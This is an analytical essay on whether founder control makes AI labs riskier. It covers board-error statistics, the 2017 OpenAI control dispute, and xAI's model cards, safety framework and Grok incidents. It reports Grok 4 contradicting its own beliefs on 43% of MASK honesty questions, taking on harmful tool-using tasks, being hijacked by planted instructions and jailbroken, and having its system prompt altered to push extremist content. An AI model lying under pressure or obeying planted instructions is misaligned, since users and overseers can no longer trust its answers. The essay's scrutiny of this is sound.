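The case against founder control begins with the fact that anyone who runs a lab will sometimes think a model is safer than it is. Directors and investors can catch some of those mistakes before release if they have the power to overrule the person in charge. A controlling founder takes that power away, and customers, courts and employees can't fully replace it. If all of this is true, a lab with a controlling founder will release dangerous models more often than a similar lab without one, even if the founder cares about safety as much as anyone else.

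Few people would dispute the argument's starting point. For example, OpenAI tests its models extensively, but its agents still broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The argument's later steps are more doubtful, especially the claim that directors and investors correct mistakes about safety.

### How several judgements reduce error

Suppose a lab has a dangerous model and will release it only if it overestimates the model's safety by more than two standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. If errors follow a bell curve, one person deciding alone overestimates safety by that much 2.3% of the time.

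Now suppose five directors each estimate the model's safety, and the company goes by the average. One director's optimism partly cancels another's pessimism. It doesn't cancel completely, because they all read the same test results and may share the same blind spots. Correlation measures how closely their errors move together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If each person's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the average of n estimates has a variance, which is the standard deviation squared, of

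(1 + (n − 1) × correlation) ÷ n.

With five directors and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is (1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.6, and the standard deviation is about 0.77. The mistake that was two standard deviations away for one person is now about 2.6 standard deviations away (2 ÷ 0.77), so the board makes it about 0.5% of the time.

| Correlation between the five directors' errors | Standard deviation of their average | Chance of releasing the dangerous model |
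|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | About 4 in a million |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.3% |

The difference adds up over time. If a lab faces 20 such decisions and its errors on them are independent, one person deciding alone has a 37% chance of releasing at least one dangerous model, while the board has about a 9% chance. A bigger board would not help much. With a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred directors would make the mistake about 0.2% of the time on each decision, so the independence of directors' judgement matters more than how many directors there are.

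Averaging also reduces the chance of the opposite mistake, holding back a safe model. In this example, a board judges more accurately than a founder, though its members are no more cautious.

Real boards vote instead of averaging their estimates. If each of the five directors has one vote, the middle estimate decides, and the chance of the mistake is about 0.6%, nearly as low as before. But a founder with just over half the votes decides alone, which brings the chance back to 2.3%. Mira Murati's reported five votes out of nine at Thinking Machines would have the same effect as holding all nine.

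### Good founders and bad founders

Everyone in that example judges risk equally well. Real founders differ in how well they judge it, and a controlling founder also chooses the people around him. Sah and Stiglitz (1991), in *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations*, studied what happens when one boss appoints his subordinates and his own successor. In their model, good managers are more likely than bad ones to appoint good managers, and centralising appointments makes the number of good managers vary more without changing its average.

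Suppose good managers appoint good managers 80% of the time, and bad managers do so 40% of the time. In the long run, two thirds of managers are good. If two separate bosses each fill one post, both posts go to good managers 44% of the time and to bad ones 11% of the time. If a single boss fills both, those figures rise to 48% and 15%.

This partly supports founder control, since a founder with excellent judgement can build a better lab than a divided board would. But a founder with poor judgement is more likely to appoint directors and safety staff who share it. Sah and Stiglitz show that decentralisation does better when each additional good manager adds less than the one before. AI safety probably resembles that case, because an excellent release can't make up for a disastrous one. In their model, bosses are also replaced each period, whereas a bad controlling founder can stay for decades.

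### Boards that defer to the founder

A board reduces error only if its members form their own views. If four directors accept the founder's estimate, the correlation between the five members' errors is 1, and the board is wrong as often as the founder would be alone. This can happen even when the founder holds a minority of the votes.

Tesla is the best-documented example among Musk's companies. In 2018 its board granted him stock options later valued at about $56 billion, and a shareholder sued. In 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that Musk controlled Tesla and had failed to prove that the pay was entirely fair to the company (summarised in O'Connell, 2025, *Current Month (December 2025)*). He owned only about 22% of the shares at the time. The court found that the directors who negotiated for Tesla had close personal or financial ties to him, and that Tesla had wrongly told shareholders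 that key directors were independent, and it cancelled the award.

On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay package. It ruled only that cancellation had been the wrong remedy and awarded nominal damages instead, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025). Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk’s Pay Package* notes that the justices did not decide whether Musk had controlled Tesla. O’Connell quotes them as having "varying views" on whether anyone had done wrong. The findings about the board therefore remain one judge's conclusions, which the higher court neither endorsed nor rejected.

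A board that deferred to Musk on pay would probably also defer to him on safety, because judging whether a new AI model is dangerous is harder than comparing a pay package with what other companies offer. But the case was only about pay, and directors who gave way on that might still have resisted on safety. Shareholders had also approved the options, as Cadwalader's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Total Rescission of Musk Pay* notes, so the board wasn't defying them.

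Directors can also share a bias without deferring to anyone. Suppose all five own shares that will rise if the model goes on sale, and this adds half a standard deviation to each one's estimate of its safety. With a correlation of 0.5, they now release the dangerous model 2.6% of the time, slightly more often than one unbiased founder, because averaging reduces random errors but not a shared bias. This is the best reply that supporters of founder control can make, since they think investors' interest in profit is such a bias.

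A founder can also get the benefit of averaging without giving up any votes. If he asks four advisers for independent estimates and gives each as much weight as his own, he makes the mistake only 0.5% of the time. But his control lets him ignore good advice, and advisers he can dismiss may tell him what he wants to hear. If Devin Kim is right that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns, his former colleagues have a reason not to raise their own.

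### Whether boards and investors have pressed for safety

Boards and investors can catch safety mistakes only if they look for them, and there is little evidence that they do. OpenAI's founders at least planned for board review. In November 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published. But product safety was not the reason the board dismissed Altman in 2023, according to the law firm that investigated.

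Investors' known demands mostly concern money and votes. Some of DeepSeek's investors wanted it to charge users more, and investors in Safe Superintelligence reportedly wanted progress towards a product. The pension funds that objected to SpaceX's share structure were defending shareholders' rights, and their complaint had little to do with AI.

Based on the public record, the argument is stronger about what an independent board could do than about what AI boards have done, although directors may have stopped dangerous releases in private. The argument's claim about investors is weaker still, because investors might make a lab less cautious.

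A substitute for the board is harder to find. Courts, regulators and customers usually react only after a release, and employees can't overrule the founder. Unless a law gives an outside body the power to block a release, only the board can both read the test results beforehand and order the chief executive to wait. A controlling founder deprives the board of this power, which even a weak board could otherwise use.

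### The same problem between labs

A board can protect the public only from its own lab's mistakes. When several labs could release the same dangerous technology, the public's safety depends on the judgement of the lab that is most optimistic about the risks.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, each of whom can take some action without the others' consent. Each person estimates the action's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is actually harmful, the person who most overestimates its value is the most likely to take it. The larger the group, the greater the chance that at least one person makes a big enough mistake to act, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

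In one of their examples, an action does harm equal to one standard deviation of the error in people's estimates of its value. A single person would wrongly take it about 16% of the time. If five people decide separately, the chance that at least one of them takes it is about 58%, even though none of them is selfish or unusually careless.

The curse makes errors inside each lab more serious. Suppose five labs could all build the dangerous model from the earlier example, and their errors are unrelated. If a lone founder decides at each lab, the chance that at least one lab releases the model is about 11%. If each lab instead has a five-member board with a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 2.4%, roughly the same as for a single lab where a lone founder decides.

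One reckless founder is enough to cause the harm, however cautious the others are. The effects of good and bad controlling founders therefore don't cancel out across the industry, even if their numbers are equal.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. The group could hold a majority vote, which comes close to the best possible result in their five-person model. If people can't communicate, each can demand a more favourable estimate before acting. In a version where harmful and beneficial actions are equally common, a person acting alone should act whenever the estimate is above zero. With two people able to act, each should require an estimate at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four people, at least 1. A controlling founder could adopt this rule without asking anyone, but he would have to accept that he might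 be too optimistic.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* also raises an objection to its own proposal, which is that much of what people now consider progress came from individuals who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most people with the same access would probably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply, cites this concession as a reason to doubt that unilateral action needs discouraging. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra defiance helped. Frontier labs don't seem too deferential. They also profit from releasing models, which makes a mistaken release more likely than if everyone were unselfish.

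### Promises that one person can revoke

A founder who recognises these dangers might promise to be careful, for instance by testing every model and delaying any that fail. Outsiders have little reason to rely on that promise if he can withdraw it whenever he likes. He may be sincere when he makes it, but he may have to keep it after a rival has overtaken him or a delay has become expensive. The usual solution to this commitment problem is a commitment device, an arrangement that penalises someone for breaking a promise or prevents him from breaking it. A controlling founder has trouble creating one within his own company because he has the votes to undo most of its rules.

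xAI once had a modest commitment of this kind. Musk set it up in Nevada as a benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider the public as well as shareholders. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required an outside assessment and a public report on its impact every year. xAI reportedly gave up this status by May 2024, little more than a year after Musk registered the company.

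Few people seem to have noticed that xAI had stopped being a public benefit corporation. OpenAI (2025) still described it as one in court papers filed against Musk and xAI in April 2025. If the reported date is right, xAI had given up the status 11 months earlier, and even OpenAI's lawyers had missed the change. Such a commitment gives outsiders very little assurance if the company can drop it without their finding out.

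Musk may have needed other people's agreement to end xAI's benefit status, which makes the example less clear-cut. A Nevada company ends that status by amending its articles of incorporation, as Justia's *2019 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2019) sets out. Under the definition published by the Nevada Legislature, the amendment needs at least two thirds of the votes in every class of shares, including classes that normally can't vote. The public, which the status was meant to benefit, had no vote, but outside investors with their own class of shares could have blocked the change. How they voted is not public. If xAI followed the law, either its investors consented or Musk and his allies held two thirds of every class.

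### The 2017 dispute over OpenAI

The people negotiating with Musk over OpenAI's future in 2017 faced the commitment problem. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and Musk was one of its co-founders and main donors. He and the others agreed that it needed a for-profit company to raise enough money for computing, but they disagreed about who should control that company.

Musk set out his terms in an email on 13 September. He would appoint four directors and the other founders three, so he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He added that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members. At 16, he would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He wrote that he and his co-founders should probably lose if everyone else on a board that size opposed them.

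But under the terms in the same email, he could have stopped the board from growing. New directors could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, that meant six votes, so Musk's four appointees could have turned down every candidate and kept him in control for as long as he wanted.

A week later Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of the other co-founders, wrote to Musk and Altman. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want to control it, but they had come to doubt this during the negotiations. For example, he insisted on being chief executive even though he said he hated the job. They feared that he would keep control as the company got closer to AGI, even if he didn't intend to at the time.

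Musk had argued that Sutskever and Brockman's greatest power was their freedom to leave. They replied that this would stop being true once the company was on track to build AGI, because the company would then matter more than any individual. They also questioned Altman's motives and asked why he wanted the title of chief executive so much.

They admitted that they had nearly agreed to Musk's terms without mentioning these concerns. "We didn't raise them because we were afraid to," they wrote. They had worried about damaging the relationship, and the money they expected to make within two or three years had kept them from pressing him about control. Two senior colleagues had therefore hidden serious doubts from Musk before he had a controlling shareholder's power to dismiss them. Employees of a founder who already has that power have more to fear.

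Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the other founders made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for them to create a startup. In an earlier account of the talks, OpenAI wrote that Musk had withheld money during the negotiations and that the investor Reid Hoffman had covered salaries and running costs. Without another backer, the other founders might have found it much harder to refuse Musk.

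In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman offered to give up personal control and make themselves easy to fire. Sutskever now runs Safe Superintelligence, where he appears to have the kind of control he had objected to.

Musk tells the story differently. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he sued OpenAI and accused Altman and Brockman of turning to moneymaking behind his back after he had put in $38 million. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* describes his court filings as maintaining that he had wanted OpenAI to stay essentially philanthropic. The published emails make that hard to accept as a full account of 2017, since he was negotiating for a majority of a for-profit company. But OpenAI was his opponent in the case and chose which emails to publish. The emails also don't show whether OpenAI later broke promises to its donors.

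The trial also left open whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims. Musk responded that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity and that the only question was when they had done it, The Free Press Journal reported. He announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

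## Which Grok models came with safety documents

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one six weeks later. By August 2026 it had a card ready on the day it released Grok 4.6. Its safety framework became less specific over roughly the same period. The August 2025 version set two numerical limits for releasing a model, while the June 2026 version gives none. Musk controlled xAI throughout, so his control can't by itself explain either change.

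### Release dates and card dates

| Model | Released | Date on the card | Delay | Safety tests reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | No card known | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | Refusals, jailbreaks, hijacking, honesty, political bias, persuasion, biology, chemistry, hacking |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Late August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | Little or none | The same three groups of tests as Grok 4 |
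| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | None | Refusals and others |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None | Grok 4's refusal tests and others |
| Grok 4.20 | 10 March 2026, to developers | 7 April 2026 | 28 days | Misuse, loss of control, weapons, hacking, manipulation |
| Grok 4.3 | Before July 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unknown | Unconfirmed |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days | Refusals, jailbreaks, hacking, biology, chemistry, self-harm, honesty, political bias |
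| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026, corrected 17 August | None | As for Grok 4.5, without political bias |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unknown | xAI cites two tests of refusals |
| Grok 4.8 | Limited rollout planned for mid-November 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unknown | Unconfirmed |

The date for Grok 4 comes from Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page for customers of its cloud service. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported that of Grok 4.6 on 12 August. The date for Grok 4.20 is the least certain, because it comes from AI CERTs' *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push*, an article from a company that sells professional certificates. The card dates are the ones xAI printed on the cards, though it may have posted some of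 them a little later.

Grok 3 apparently had no model card for at least its first six months. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a commentary on the AI safety sites LessWrong and AI Lab Watch, describes the Grok 4 model card as xAI's first.

Before Grok 4.6, xAI published model cards promptly for cheaper versions or updates of Grok 4. The longest known delay was for Grok 4 itself, which xAI promoted as an advance on the best existing models, and the public would have learned the most from its card. Grok 4.6 is the exception, since xAI called it its most capable model and published its card on the day of release.

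### The July 2025 criticism

The day after Grok 4's release, the programmer Simon Willison noted that it had no model card. A week later, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted the lack of a safety report with Musk's long-standing warnings about AI.

Two researchers at competing labs also objected on X. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called it reckless. Marks acknowledged problems with how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released models, but argued that they at least did some safety testing beforehand and documented the results.

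Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he didn't include the results. Nolan found that xAI also claimed to have done internal tests but gave no details.

Everyone in this exchange had a stake in it. Barak and Marks worked for xAI's competitors, while Hendrycks was defending a company he advised and had co-written at least three of the tests that xAI later reported in the card. Anyone could check whether a card existed, so the critics' employers have no bearing on that point. Their employers matter more to claims about what xAI had done privately, which Barak and Marks were in a poor position to know.

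### No tests, no publication or late publication

The critics' complaints could mean that xAI ran no safety tests, published no results, or published them late.

The claim that xAI ran no tests is the most serious and has the least support. Hendrycks, who was better placed to know than the critics, contradicted it. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which the company eventually published, doesn't settle the matter. It reports results for the versions of Grok 4 "now available to our customers" but gives no dates for the tests, so xAI may have run some of them before July and the rest afterwards. For later models, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) both state that the company tested the model before release.

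xAI published a safety document for Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after releasing the model. Since then, it has been accurate to criticise xAI for publishing late, but not for publishing nothing.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

Other labs also released models without timely reports that spring. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the model's first card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and decided not to publish a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. It later put some of the model's safety results on a web page.

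By one measure, GPT-4.1 did worse than Grok 4, which eventually got a full card. No founder controls OpenAI, so missing cards aren't unique to founder-controlled labs. A lab that decides which of its own models count as frontier models can exempt itself from publishing a card.

xAI's case was still unusual. It waited about twice as long as Google, and it gave no comparable reason for the delay. Grok 4 was also its best model, whereas OpenAI released a more capable one, o3, two days after GPT-4.1 and published a system card for it the same day. Google and OpenAI had earlier cards that outsiders could consult for an idea of how each lab tested its models. xAI had none, and its safety framework was still a draft.

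### The figures in the Grok 4 card

xAI divided its tests of Grok 4 into three groups. Tests of abuse potential measure how easily people can get the model to do something harmful. Tests of concerning propensities look for habits such as lying or flattering the user. Tests of dual-use capabilities measure knowledge and skills that can serve both research and attacks. The table gives a range where xAI reported different results for its website and for the service through which developers use the model.

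| Test | What it measures | Grok 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Share that the model answers | 0% |
| The same requests with jailbreaks | Share that the model answers | 0–1% |
| AgentHarm | Share of harmful tasks the model takes on when it can use software tools | 14% |
| AgentDojo | Share of attempts to hijack the model that succeed | 2% |
| MASK | Share of questions on which the model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure | 43% |
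| Political bias | Difference in tone between answers to mirrored political questions, from 0 to 1 | 0.36 |
| BioLP-bench | Share of errors found in biology lab instructions | 44–47% (experts 38.4%) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Share of practical virology questions answered correctly | 60–71% (experts 22.1%) |
| CyBench | Share of 40 hacking challenges solved | 43% |

The virology result is the most worrying. xAI turned off the model's safeguards for the capability tests, and Grok 4 scored about three times as high as human experts. xAI pointed out that a high score shows a greater capability to help with weapons, not necessarily a greater risk. The risk depends on whether Grok 4 refuses to give that help, so xAI added filters that block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons.

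xAI's results suggest that Grok 4 is very good at refusing harmful requests. xAI wrote thousands of them in six languages and had another AI model judge the answers. Grok 4 did less well when it could act through software tools. On the AgentHarm test, it took on about one harmful task in seven without any jailbreak. AgentHarm can also test a model under jailbreak attacks, but xAI didn't report that result.

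A tester using MASK to measure honesty questions the model in a situation where lying would be useful. The tester then asks separately what the model believes and compares the two answers. Grok 4 contradicted itself on 43% of questions, even with instructions to be honest.

Those instructions were part of the system prompt, the text a developer gives a model before a user's first message. xAI also put its rules on refusing harmful requests there, and found that Grok 4 then refused far more such requests. But according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI apparently added those rules only in late August. If so, the near-perfect refusal results describe Grok 4 after that change, and the model people used in July may have been considerably less safe.

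Microsoft's testing supports some scepticism. Microsoft found Grok 4 less aligned than the other models it had evaluated and sold in the same way, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. It may have used different attacks, or left out xAI's system prompt. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, but it earns money by selling access to Grok 4, so it had little reason to exaggerate the model's faults to its customers.

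xAI also admitted in the card that previous generations of Grok had been willing to help with serious crimes and easy to hijack with planted instructions. This information would have been useful to Grok 3 users in February.

### How xAI's safety framework changed

xAI published its first draft framework on 10 February 2025, as leaders met in Paris for an international AI summit. It had promised at an earlier summit in Seoul to have a framework by then. The draft had a table of tests with the limits left blank. For example, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) gave the limit on the Virology Capabilities Test as "X%", with 15% as an illustration. The best AI models of the time already scored 35.4%, so xAI presumably meant the limit to apply with safeguards turned on. xAI's revised *RMF Draft* (2025) followed ten days later with the same blanks.

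xAI had promised an updated version within three months but took six. It released Grok 4 after missing its own deadline and before finishing the framework, so no numerical limits applied to the model when it came out. The final version, like the Grok 4 card, is dated 20 August.

| Version | Numerical limits | Whether exceeding one stops a release |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025, draft | Left blank | Not settled |
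| August 2025 | Answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions below 1 in 20; dishonesty on MASK below 1 in 2 | Normally, but xAI may decide that the benefits outweigh the risk |
| December 2025 | The same two | The same, with a review before release |
| June 2026 | None given | xAI must judge the risks acceptable |

In the August text, xAI (2025) called its two limits "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment". The biology and chemistry limit used a private set of questions that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They included dangerous questions about planning an attack, obtaining restricted materials or growing a pathogen. A model met the limit if it answered fewer than 5% of them. xAI set no numerical limit for hacking because outside testers had judged its models less capable than a human professional.

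Five per cent may be too high when someone is determined to get an answer. If each rewording of a question had an independent 5% chance of working, a person who tried 14 versions would have a better than even chance of success. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses a question will often refuse similar ones. Someone might also need answers to many different questions to build a weapon, which would make success much less likely.

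The MASK limit is even easier to meet. Grok 4 passed despite lying on 43% of the questions, and a model that lied on 49% would have passed too. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, so meeting the limit is little evidence of safety. A model could answer these questions honestly and still act against its developer's wishes when given software tools.

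The same commentary criticizes xAI for not reporting whether Grok 4 met the limit on biology and chemistry. The refusal figures in the card came from a broader set of questions about crime, so they don't show whether Grok 4 met it.

### Who decides, and whether a limit stops a release

None of the published versions of xAI's framework names a person or committee with the power to approve a release. In August 2025 xAI wrote that it designates "risk owners", who are responsible for reducing particular risks. In the December version, xAI (2025) also made them responsible for periodically auditing whether the company follows the framework. Risk owners can report a problem, but the text does not give them the power to block a model. In the December version, xAI also introduced reviews of test results before release and wrote that the framework complied with a new Californian law.

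Naming a risk owner would let outsiders ask whether that person had agreed to a release, but it would not bind Musk, who could dismiss the risk owner or rewrite the framework. xAI also promised in August 2025 that employees could report breaches of the framework anonymously and would be protected from retaliation. Devin Kim, who alleges in his lawsuit that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns, left the following month.

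In the 2025 versions, xAI also included an exception to its limits, writing that the expected benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks identified by a test. It gave the reasonable example of providing a model that is good at hacking to trusted security experts, who would use it to find and repair weaknesses. However, xAI didn't restrict the exception to cases like that one.

There is some evidence that xAI released a model even though it exceeded a safety limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* complains that xAI treated coding agents as exempt from its honesty limit, which was based on the MASK benchmark, although the framework made no exceptions for a model's purpose. This implies that a coding model, probably Grok Code Fast 1, had exceeded the limit. If so, xAI set aside one of its only two limits within about a week of adopting them.

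In June 2026, xAI (2026) adopted stricter wording. It says it will release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, requires its tests before any public release, and promises to leave a margin of safety. But it removed both numbers and did not publish the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. An outsider could have compared Grok 4's 43% on MASK with the old limit of 50%, but the new text gives no limit to compare it with.

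The June version requires a full risk assessment at least once a year, while smaller tests for an updated model are optional. xAI released three models between July and September 2026, so it could comply without fully reassessing each one, although its cards show that it tested at least two.

### Grok 4.5 and the late card

Grok 4.5 launched without a model card, as Park (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. The company published one dated 14 July, six days after the launch. xAI had just renamed itself SpaceXAI and has used that name on its cards since then. On its *Trust & Safety* web page, the company claims to publish a detailed card for every frontier model, but it does not promise to do so by the release date.

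SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is 22 pages long, compared with the seven pages of tests and explanation that came with Grok 4, but it has a different emphasis. The company described the card's main purpose as detailing what Grok 4.5 can do, and the safety tests start on page 14.

Grok 4.5's dishonesty rate on MASK was 0.67% and Grok 4's was 43%, but the two figures are not comparable because xAI had changed the scoring. It had already modified MASK for its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), and for Grok 4.5 it no longer counted an answer as a lie if the model was obviously playing a role. This may be a fairer measure, since playing a role isn't lying. But without results for both models under the same rules, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from greater honesty. xAI also stopped treating MASK as a limit, calling the result a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail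 result".

Grok 4.5 did well on the weapons tests, refusing 97.9% of dangerous biology questions and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry questions. The shares it failed to refuse, 2.1% and 3.3%, would both be within the old limit of 5% if xAI used similar questions.

### Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 and the missing thresholds

xAI published a card for Grok 4.6 on the day of release and corrected it five days later. The corrections, listed at the front of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), affected the results on honesty, self-harm and hacking requests, among others. Early customers therefore had some wrong figures, but they could see that xAI had changed them.

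| Share of unsafe responses | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in general | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| xAI's standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Harmful or borderline hacking requests | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Self-harm | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Dishonesty on the revised MASK | 0.67% | 1.90% |

xAI reported several results that had become worse, which makes the card more credible. Grok 4.6 resisted the company's own jailbreaks almost perfectly but did worse than its predecessor on a public set. One explanation is that xAI had trained the model against attacks it already knew about. It also left out the test of political bias, on which Grok 4.5 had scored 20.4%.

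xAI claimed that Grok 4.6 scored below its framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biology and chemistry knowledge. The June 2026 framework gives no figures for those thresholds, so outsiders can't check the claim. With its safeguards off, Grok 4.6 answered 67.4% of the virology questions correctly, roughly three times what experts score. If the claim is true, any limit xAI has for that score must be higher than 67.4%.

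Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) relayed the company's claim that its new safeguards had set records on two tests, LatchBio for biology requests and HackerBench for hacking requests. xAI designed HackerBench and uses it internally, so that record is weak evidence that Grok 4.7 is safer than competing models. It is unconfirmed whether xAI published a card for Grok 4.7. If it didn't, it broke its stated practice of publishing one for every frontier model.

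### What the cards can establish about testing

A card published on release day is better evidence of earlier testing than one published weeks later, because testing and writing take time. The Grok 4.6 card therefore makes it very likely that xAI did substantial testing before release. The Grok 4.5 card is less conclusive because xAI could have run some of its tests on the final version of the model during the six days after launch.

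For Grok Code Fast 1, xAI tested honesty and resistance to abuse on the final model, but tested dangerous capabilities on an earlier version close to release. This is a reasonable way to save time if the later changes were small. For the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI reused Grok 4's refusal questions, which also saves time and makes the models easier to compare. But the results become less informative if developers train new models to do well on familiar questions.

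Outside testing would resolve some of these doubts. xAI gave unnamed outside evaluators a version of Grok 4.6 without safeguards, and reported that they confirmed the company's findings about the model's hacking abilities. The evaluators' own report would be stronger evidence, particularly if it included any disagreements with xAI.

The cards contain little about what xAI does when a test goes badly. xAI added filters because of Grok 4's biology and chemistry scores, which is the clearest example of a result changing a product. xAI didn't say in the Grok 4, 4.5 and 4.6 cards who reviewed the results or whether anyone objected to a release.

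## Grok's public failures and Musk's part in them

Grok's best-known failures happened in public, so outsiders can compare them with xAI's later explanations. They count against founder control only if Musk's control contributed to them. A fair test is whether someone who could overrule him would probably have prevented the failure or corrected it sooner. By that test, the sexualised images of December 2025 and January 2026 are the strongest evidence against founder control, and the political failures of 2025 are much weaker evidence.

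### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok began telling people on X about "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated posts. The phrase refers to a supposed campaign to kill white South Africans, for which there is no good evidence. xAI said the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt for Grok's account on X. The company did not name the person or explain the motive.

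Musk grew up in South Africa and had made similar claims on X. He could have ordered the change, or an employee could have made it to please or embarrass him, and no public evidence shows which. If xAI's account is true, the immediate cause was that one employee could rewrite Grok's instructions without a colleague's approval, a fault any new company might have.

xAI had already had a warning in February 2025, when users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. Three months later, the company evidently still had no reliable check on changes to Grok's instructions.

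xAI stopped the "white genocide" replies within hours, after users complained. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts, review every change to them and monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic stereotypes and called itself "MechaHitler" on X. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped the account from replying in text.

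Willison first suspected two lines in the published system prompt. One told Grok to assume that subjective opinions from the media were biased, and the other told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. On 12 July xAI blamed different instructions, which an update had brought back from old code. These told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people and that it should match the tone of the post it was answering, so it imitated extremists who wrote to it. xAI said the update had been active for 16 hours.

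Willison noted that the prompts xAI had published did not include those instructions. The openness xAI had promised in May therefore did not help outsiders find the problem. He also passed on an objection from another programmer, Ian Bicking, that changing the system prompt could not push other companies' models into racism so easily. If Bicking is right, xAI had trained Grok with weaker safeguards, and its explanation covers only part of the cause.

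Musk had set the general direction. In June he complained that Grok was repeating what the traditional media said, and promised to work on it. He then asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to train it on, and on 4 July he announced that Grok had improved significantly. Nobody has shown that he wrote or approved the instructions that xAI blamed. A hired chief executive could have given staff the same direction, and few boards would read a system prompt. Musk's control would matter more if employees had objected and he had overruled them, but there is no public evidence of that.

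Users and the press, rather than customers, forced the correction. Less than a week later, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

After xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, users found that it sometimes answered controversial questions by searching X for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison reproduced this and thought xAI probably had not intended it, because the system prompt contained no instruction to do so.

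xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July. Asked what it thought, Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was made by xAI, and so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The correction took about a week and followed public ridicule.

Grok passed on Musk's opinions to users who had asked for its own. His voting control has little to do with this failure. His fame is a better explanation, because so much of what people write about xAI treats his views and the company's as the same. A well-known chief executive with no shares might cause the same problem, but it is still an awkward fault in a lab run by one person.

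### The sexualised images

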